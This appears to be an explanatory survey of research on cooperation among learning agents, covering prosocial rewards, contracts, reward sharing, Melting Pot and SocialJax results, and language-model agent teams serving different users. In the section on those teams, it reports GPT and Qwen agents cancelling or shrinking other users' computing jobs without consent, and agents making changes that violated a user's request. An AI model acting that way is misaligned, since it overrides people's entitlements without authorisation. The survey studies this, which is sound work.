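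Peysakhovich and Lerer made agents prosocial by having them weigh the partner's payoff, using the same formula as above. At s = 0.5, when one agent hunts alone, both receive −0.5, the average of the hunter's −2 and the forager's 1. Hunting is then the better choice when the partner is more than 37.5% likely to hunt. The researchers proved that a higher s for either agent enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting, and that if even one agent's s is high enough, joint hunting becomes the only outcome that attracts the learners. With the payoffs in their experiment, however, the second result requires s = 1, where an agent ignores its own payoff entirely, so the even weighting they tested made joint hunting more likely but did not guarantee it.

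In two-player games, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In larger groups, the effect depended on how the agents were connected. When five agents formed a star, with one at the centre connected to the other four, a prosocial agent at the centre greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When all the agents were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. Results also varied in games on a grid. In one, agents could grab a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent helped because its partner could easily discover the benefit of waiting. In another, a stag chased the nearest agent, and one prosocial agent made little difference because the pair seldom stepped on the stag together by chance.

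A stag hunt is a favourable case for the reply. Selfish agents do best by hunting together and only need to expect that the others will join, so a prosocial agent can end up raising its own payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a prosocial agent in a social dilemma may instead be exploited.

### Formal contracts

Agents can also change each other's incentives by agreement. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a binding contract before play begins, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the contract transfers reward between agents according to what they do. Agents can still defect, but they lose reward if they do.

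With the payoffs used here, a contract could require any defector to pay the other agent 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. If only one defects, it keeps 2.5 of its 5 and the cooperator receives 2.5. These are the same payoffs as with s = 0.5. Selfish agents should be willing to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get 1 each, and with it they would both cooperate and get 3 each.

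Christoffersen and colleagues proved a much more general result. Suppose that all agents see the full state, one agent makes the proposal, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Then every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one in which each agent would still be acting in its own interest from any point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.)

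The proof also shows that the proposer can offer terms that leave the others no better off than they would be without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could charge a signing fee of 2 and end up with 5, leaving its partner with 1, as under mutual defection. If several agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed. The contract solves the dilemma, but the agents may still have many conflicts, including over who gets to write it.

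In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts did much better than letting agents make gifts without a prior commitment. In one test, an ambulance was stuck behind ordinary cars. The ambulance lost 100 points for every step of delay and each car lost 1, so the cars had no selfish reason to let it pass, but the ambulance could profitably pay them to make way. In the three more complex games, agents were trained first on random contracts and then on which ones to propose and accept. In almost every case, they did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. Designing the contracts still took human insight, because the researchers decided in advance what each contract could pay for, such as each piece of rubbish an agent removed from a river, and left only the price to the agents.

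### How much reward agents have to share

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) asked how little of their reward agents can share and still make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. Their agents transfer actual reward instead of valuing each other's. In a prisoner's dilemma where the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, each agent has to give away at least a quarter of its reward for this to work.

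The share of its reward that each agent must give away can rise steeply with the size of the group. In a generalised version of the dilemma, defecting earns an agent 1, while cooperating gives the others 3 to divide equally. Each agent has to give away 40% of its reward in a group of three and 75% in a group of ten. The share approaches 100% as the group grows, because each agent receives less of the benefit when another cooperates. But if each agent's cooperation benefits only one particular neighbour, giving away a quarter is enough in a group of any size, provided each agent gives that quarter to the one whose choice affects it.

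For games too complex to solve on paper, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold by training agents that were selfish at first and gradually making them share more of their rewards. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as the agents take more. The group averaged 295 apples when each agent kept 33% of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river, the threshold was between 25 and 29%. One agent in that game ended up only cleaning, and all its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

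With seven agents, a fully shared reward means each agent keeps one seventh, or 14%, of its own reward. In a second round of training, Willis and colleagues got the best results in both games when agents shared just enough to reach the threshold. They suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward learns more easily which of its actions led to reward. If so, the credit-assignment problem is a reason not to convert a dilemma fully into a shared-reward problem. Sharing also left the coordination problem unsolved. Even after the conflict had gone, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples in total than a single agent working alone.

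### Who would agree to share

Suppose two companies each build an agent for the original prisoner's dilemma, and each decides privately whether to train it with s = 0.5 or s = 0. An agent with s = 0.5 always cooperates and one with s = 0 always defects, so the choice of s is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. If only one company builds a sharing agent, it gets 0 and its rival gets 5, and each company does better with s = 0 whatever the other does. This incentive is the most serious difficulty for the reply. Willis and colleagues make the related point that adopting prosocial rewards may not be rational for self-interested agents.

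Binding transfers do better, because an agent that gives money away changes the recipient's incentives. Suppose only the row agent shares, and it commits to paying 30% of its earnings to the column agent. The row agent still prefers to defect. If the column agent also defects, it gets 1.3 (1 plus 30% of 1). If it cooperates, it gets 1.5 (30% of 5), so it cooperates. The row agent keeps 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Paying a partner unconditionally can therefore be profitable, even though caring about a selfish partner leads to heavy losses. But each company would rather be the one that pays 30% and defects, and if both commit to paying 30%, their agents are back in the game of Chicken at s = 0.3.

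In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested principal has good reason to accept an agreement that takes effect only if both sides sign, but in Chicken it may not. In the version of Chicken that Willis and colleagues analyse, mutual cooperation gives each side 3 and a lone defector gets 4, so a principal that expects the other side to give way anyway would get 1 less by signing. They conclude that in a game like this, no transfer agreement can be rational for every belief an agent might hold.

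The parties also have to agree on the terms. In one example from the same paper, the row agent's payoffs are three times as large as the column agent's, and mutual cooperation produces a total of 12. The row agent needs 6 to be willing to cooperate and the column agent needs 2, which leaves a surplus of 4. If the column agent receives the surplus, each agent ends up with 6. A third party could instead split the surplus equally between agents that cooperate, leaving the row agent with 8 and the column agent with 4. Both divisions sustain cooperation, and the theory doesn't determine which is fair. Both also assume that the agents have a common currency and some means of enforcing the agreement.

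### One principal or several

A company that owns both agents has none of these difficulties. It can set s = 0.5 itself, and it has no reason to cheat because it receives both agents' payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a person and that person's machine "vertical" and coordination among several principals "horizontal". Imposing a shared reward requires vertical authority over every agent, and among independent principals nobody has that authority unless they first agree to create it.

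Perfect control over one's own agent doesn't remove the problem. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved that even when every agent pursues its principal's wishes faithfully and competently, the principals' collective outcome can fall arbitrarily far below the best available. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each payoff by 3 if both choose the motorway and by 2 if both choose the beach road.

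| | Motorway | Beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose these are also the passengers' own payoffs. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the total is 6. If one car took the beach road, the total would be 8, so a fleet owner who cared about the total would send one car each way. With a shared reward, the cars would still have to settle which of them takes the beach road, but both would get the same reward whichever it was. If the cars serve two strangers, the passenger on the beach road gets 2 instead of 3, and someone has to compensate that passenger.

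An outside authority can sometimes supply the missing incentives. Baumann trained a planning agent to give extra rewards and punishments to two learners that initially cooperated only a quarter of the time. The planner got them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off. In others cooperation needed continued intervention, though the rewards and punishments required shrank over time. One would expect cooperation to last in a stag hunt, where it is already an equilibrium, and to unravel in a prisoner's dilemma, where a planner that had to stay on permanently would be closer to a government than to a training method.

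Language-model agents that serve different people offer a more realistic comparison, though not a clean one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams that gave each user a separate agent. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs to run than their shared computing budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

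Conflicting interests explain only part of such gaps, because the single agent could also see everyone's requests. In the budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. In another environment, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. Three added instructions, such as a rule to book a patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, even though each agent still served its own patient. The single agent's rate was 84.3%. But some behaviour did look like rivalry. In the budget task, teams of GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

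Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own also raised the Claude teams' scores in the budget task. When Paliskara and colleagues told the leader to rank the jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. The leader in effect gave the whole group one objective. The researchers could appoint a leader because they ran the whole experiment. They warn that agents meeting in a shared workspace may not have one.

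## Experiments where agents' interests differ

In a payoff table, an agent cooperates by picking a row, but in most real dilemmas it also has to learn how to cooperate, which can take many steps and some skill. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents on two dilemmas of this kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, two of the paper's five authors, later co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

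### Apples and wolves

In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. An apple is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it and grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. A hit neither adds nor subtracts points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Each agent learned independently from its own points.

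The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed away, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. When apples were scarce, or a tagged rival stayed away for a long time, the agents learned to fire often. When apples were so plentiful that one agent couldn't have collected them all, the agents mostly left each other alone.

Leibo and his co-authors took peaceful agents from the rich settings and aggressive ones from the poor settings, paired them in every combination, and put the average scores in a two-by-two table to find out what kind of game this was. When the table met the definition of a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent scored higher by trying to remove the other, whether the other was peaceful or aggressive.

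In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a wolf earns more from a catch if the other wolf is close by. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more likely to hunt together in Wolfpack. The researchers argue that hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, that hunting in a pair is harder than hunting alone, and that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour, whether or not it was cooperative.

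### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a suite that tests how agents cope with partners from outside their training group. It began with 21 games and about 85 tests. Agents can train together in a game for as long as the researcher likes. For a test, some of them play the same game with unfamiliar agents, which the suite's designers trained in advance to behave in particular ways. The agents under test may be a small minority or the majority. Another kind of test fills every place with copies of one trained agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. Only the rewards of the agents under test count towards the score.

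The researchers used each of three learning methods to train one set of agents on their individual rewards and another on the group's average reward, except in zero-sum games, where that average is always zero. The second set, which they call prosocial, therefore learned from a shared reward in games that don't naturally have one.

The table shows average points per agent for V-MPO, the method with the best overall score. The figures for strangers are averages over the tests in each game that included unfamiliar agents.

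| Game | Own reward, training partners | Group reward, training partners | Own reward, strangers | Group reward, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 189 | 110 | 208 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 16 | 66 | 16 | 19 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 21 | 45 | 42 | 33 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 99 | 26 | 90 | 16 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 | 19 | 17 | 8 |
| Chicken | 13 | 22 | 27 | 16 |
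| Stag Hunt | 27 | 25 | 28 | 16 |
| Pure Coordination | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | 186 | 74 | 121 | 33 |

The group reward helped most in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. Agents trained on their own rewards earned nothing when they played together, while the prosocial agents, trained on the group reward, earned 189 points each. The prosocial agents also scored higher when playing with unfamiliar agents.

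In Commons Harvest: Open, a patch of apples never grows back once an agent has taken the last apple. The self-interested agents earned 16 points each, about half the 30 points earned by agents that moved at random. The prosocial agents learned restraint and earned 66, but they lost most of that advantage when they played with unfamiliar agents.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the prosocial agents did better with their training partners and worse with strangers. The clearest example of this danger is Stag Hunt, where prosocial agents trained with another method, OPRE, earned 41.6 points with their training partners but only 2.4 when they joined a population that hunted hares and wouldn't help with a stag. Self-interested OPRE agents went from 29.5 to 26.4. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

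But exploitation can't be the whole explanation. When the strangers did hunt stags, prosocial OPRE agents still earned 16.4 points, compared with 34.1 for the self-interested ones. The prosocial agents may have been less active, because an agent that learns from the group's average also gets credit for encounters between others.

Idleness was also a problem in some highly collaborative games. In Metabolic Cycles, where agents carry molecules to keep two chemical reactions running, the prosocial agents earned less than half as much as the self-interested ones, even when playing with the partners they had trained with. The researchers attribute this kind of result to the credit-assignment problem, which can produce "lazy agents" that collect the shared reward while others work. A shared reward can therefore make agents perform worse even when their interests already mostly agree.

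Results from Commons Harvest: Closed suggest that agents can also solve a dilemma without shared reward. The apples grow in rooms that a single agent can defend, so an agent that spares the last apple can expect to eat what grows later. The self-interested agents earned 99 points here, compared with 16 in the open version. The prosocial agents earned only 26 in the closed version.

Averaged over all the games, the prosocial agents scored lower than the self-interested ones. But the main score excludes the rewards of the strangers they met, who earned more on average with prosocial agents. The ranking therefore depends partly on whose rewards count, and a company that wants its agents to earn as much as possible could reasonably rank the two kinds differently from a regulator concerned with everyone on the road.

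*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but they did best in several dilemmas, including Clean Up and versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Both the learning methods and the tests had changed since 2021, so either could explain the better results in the last two. In Coins, where an agent can take its partner's coins at the partner's expense, no learning method produced cooperation.

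The larger suite also showed weak teamwork in games with little conflict. In Collaborative Cooking, which resembles Overcooked, trained agents paired with strangers generally did no better than agents that moved at random. In one test the random agent beat all of the trained agents, because it stayed out of the way of competent cooks while they interfered.

### How to win a cooperation contest

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a public contest on four Melting Pot games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Seventy-three teams submitted agents in the first phase and 23 took part in the final, which had 51 tests that no team had seen in full. Eight finalists beat the best earlier result.

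The winning team didn't use machine learning. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game, and some of the rules helped its agents recognise one another. In Territory, where agents claim walls for points, the team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the sequence as an outsider, attacked it and took its walls. In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along one side of the map. At step 35, the two nearest the water went to clean and the others went to eat.

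The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, described games in which agents must cooperate to earn a high average reward. The winners cooperated mostly with each other, and Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left outsiders badly off, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two agents from the same entry removed the only outsider and then divided the territory between themselves. The organisers concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare and score each game separately, so that a team couldn't win by excelling at only a few.

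A team in the top six came closer to testing the methods of shared-reward research. It summed its agents' individual rewards and trained the agents with VDN, which QMIX extends. In two games, training without competitors led to bad behaviour, so the team added agents that collected food for themselves. The team also relied on hand-written strategies, including ways to identify its own agents, so it is impossible to tell how much VDN contributed.

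### Partial sharing in SocialJax

A shared reward doesn't have to be all or nothing. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt nine dilemmas, mostly from Melting Pot, to run much faster. They then trained agents with different degrees of sharing. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, an agent values another agent's point half as much as its own. A ratio of 0 is pure self-interest and a ratio of 1 is a common reward. These were the average returns when agents played with their training partners:

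| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
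| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Agents did better in every game when they shared some reward, but the best amount varied. In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, the lowest level of sharing was enough. In Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when its owner gives it away, agents did much worse with anything less than a common reward. In Clean Up, they did almost twice as well with a ratio of 0.5 as with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that partial sharing makes credit assignment easier, as Willis and colleagues suggested about their own results.

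Guo and colleagues also applied methods designed for teams. MAPPO did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but did worse than simpler independent learners with a common reward in Gift Refinement and Harvest: Partnership. VDN beat self-interested learners in several games but did poorly in the harder dilemmas. The methods can therefore be useful in mixed-motive games if someone can make the agents share their rewards.

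The high scores at a ratio of 1 also depend on every agent having trained that way. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their individual rewards. In Harvest: Open, a single self-interested agent was enough to do severe damage, because it took the last apple in each patch. The cooperative agents responded by holding back even more. In Harvest: Closed, comparable damage required more than one such agent, because the apples were in two separate rooms.

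### Language models and common resources

Language models start these games with far more knowledge of social life than an agent that begins with random moves. After the 2023 contest, the organisers moved to Concordia, a simulator in which agents talk and act in everyday language. The new contest was part of the NeurIPS 2024 conference. Its first aim, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models.

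In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) found that the entrants' agents were far from cooperating reliably with unfamiliar partners, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Teammates who share a reward have little need to do either, except to correct each other's mistakes. The entrants used models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

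Another simulation from 2024, GovSim by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, gives a group of language models a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish, and lets them decide how much to take. Most of the models exhausted it, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was important to the groups that succeeded. Groups can also take too little, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports.

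### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara and colleagues' experiments with a shared computing budget and a crowded clinic come unusually close to directly comparing shared and separate objectives. The users, their requests and the language model stay the same across conditions. In one condition, a single agent serves everyone and in effect pursues their combined interests. In the other, each user has a separate agent that pursues only that user's interests. The full study covers 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models and usually 20 runs of each scenario per condition. The separate agents produced worse group outcomes in every setting, even when they could message each other.

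But the conditions also differ in ways unrelated to interests. The single agent sees every request, never waits for a reply, and can't assume that another agent will do the work. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams can do worse than a single agent even when all their members have the same assignment, so the gap alone doesn't show that conflict of interest made the teams do worse.

The clinic experiment gives some idea of how much it matters whether information is scattered. In half of the scenarios each patient explained everything in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. With scattered facts, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded in 57% of cases and its single agent in 93%. With the facts in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%, so most of that model's problem was combining the facts. Opus 5's teams trailed its single agent by 12 to 14 percentage points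 in both conditions. For most of the patients those teams failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but none had made the booking.

In the personal-assistant setting, groups of 4 to 16 users arranged a joint meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly all the teams' completed orders and bookings, the request was sent to the agent that finalised the arrangement. But that agent had seen it in only 47 to 67% of cases, because it often committed before receiving its messages.

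Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read everything. The teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check. Much of the gap was therefore due to timing. However, in 65 to 77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that violated the special request, such as removing the dish. Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish how much these changes contributed to the gap, or how many were deliberate.

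Isolating the effect of separate objectives would require a third condition, in which several agents each have their own user's information but are all told to maximise the same total. In the fourth setting, which comes closest to this, four programmers' agents shared the machines that test new code, and there wasn't time to approve every change before a deadline. With the two Claude models, the single agent achieved 92 to 93% of the best possible value, and the separate agents achieved 78 to 81%. When the researchers gave the same list of priorities to a team leader and all the agents, and the leader announced at the start which change to drop, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the list alone.

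In this setting, most of the problem seems to have been that the agents lacked a common ranking. The list may have worked because it gave them a common objective, or because they learned from it how important the other users' requests were. A further experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the agents the same facts about importance but telling them to serve only their own users.

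### Which skills carry over

Some teamwork skills are useful whatever the agents want. An agent that can predict where a teammate will go can probably also predict where a rival will go. In Gathering, the agents with larger networks used their extra ability to hit each other more often. The winners of the 2023 contest used ordinary teamwork skills, such as signalling and division of labour, to gain an advantage over strangers. These skills seem to work in mixed-motive games, but they don't necessarily make the outcome better for everyone.

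The evidence on communication is mixed. Messages can help agents settle priorities, but they can also distract them from the task. *CoDreamer* (2024) found that agents did better in four Melting Pot games when they could exchange information. But it added the individual rewards together and left out the tests with unfamiliar agents, so its result applies to agents with a shared reward. In the budget task of Paliskara and colleagues, where the agents did serve different users, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5% of cases with direct messages and 81% without, although they could still read shared notes about patients.

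Agents trained on a group reward don't seem to learn when to cooperate. They get no practice in spotting defectors or bargaining, and in Melting Pot many of them did badly against defectors. Leibo and colleagues concluded that to succeed across their games, agents would have to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation, and agents don't learn to do that from a fixed shared reward.

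None of these experiments directly tests whether practice in teamwork helps agents later learn to handle conflicting interests. Melting Pot and SocialJax put agents trained on a group reward among self-interested ones, but the agents couldn't keep learning there. A fairer test could train some agents on a version of Clean Up with a shared reward and give others the same amount of practice alone on the same map. All the agents would then keep learning, with each receiving only its own reward, before a final test with strangers.

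The test wouldn't need much computing power. Guo and colleagues can run a billion steps of a simple game such as Coins in under three hours on one graphics processor. Clean Up is slower but still runs at least 50 times faster than in the original suite. Anyone running the test would need to record the strangers' rewards as well as the agents' own, because the team-trained agents might be better at cooperating with strangers or, as in Gathering, better at removing them.
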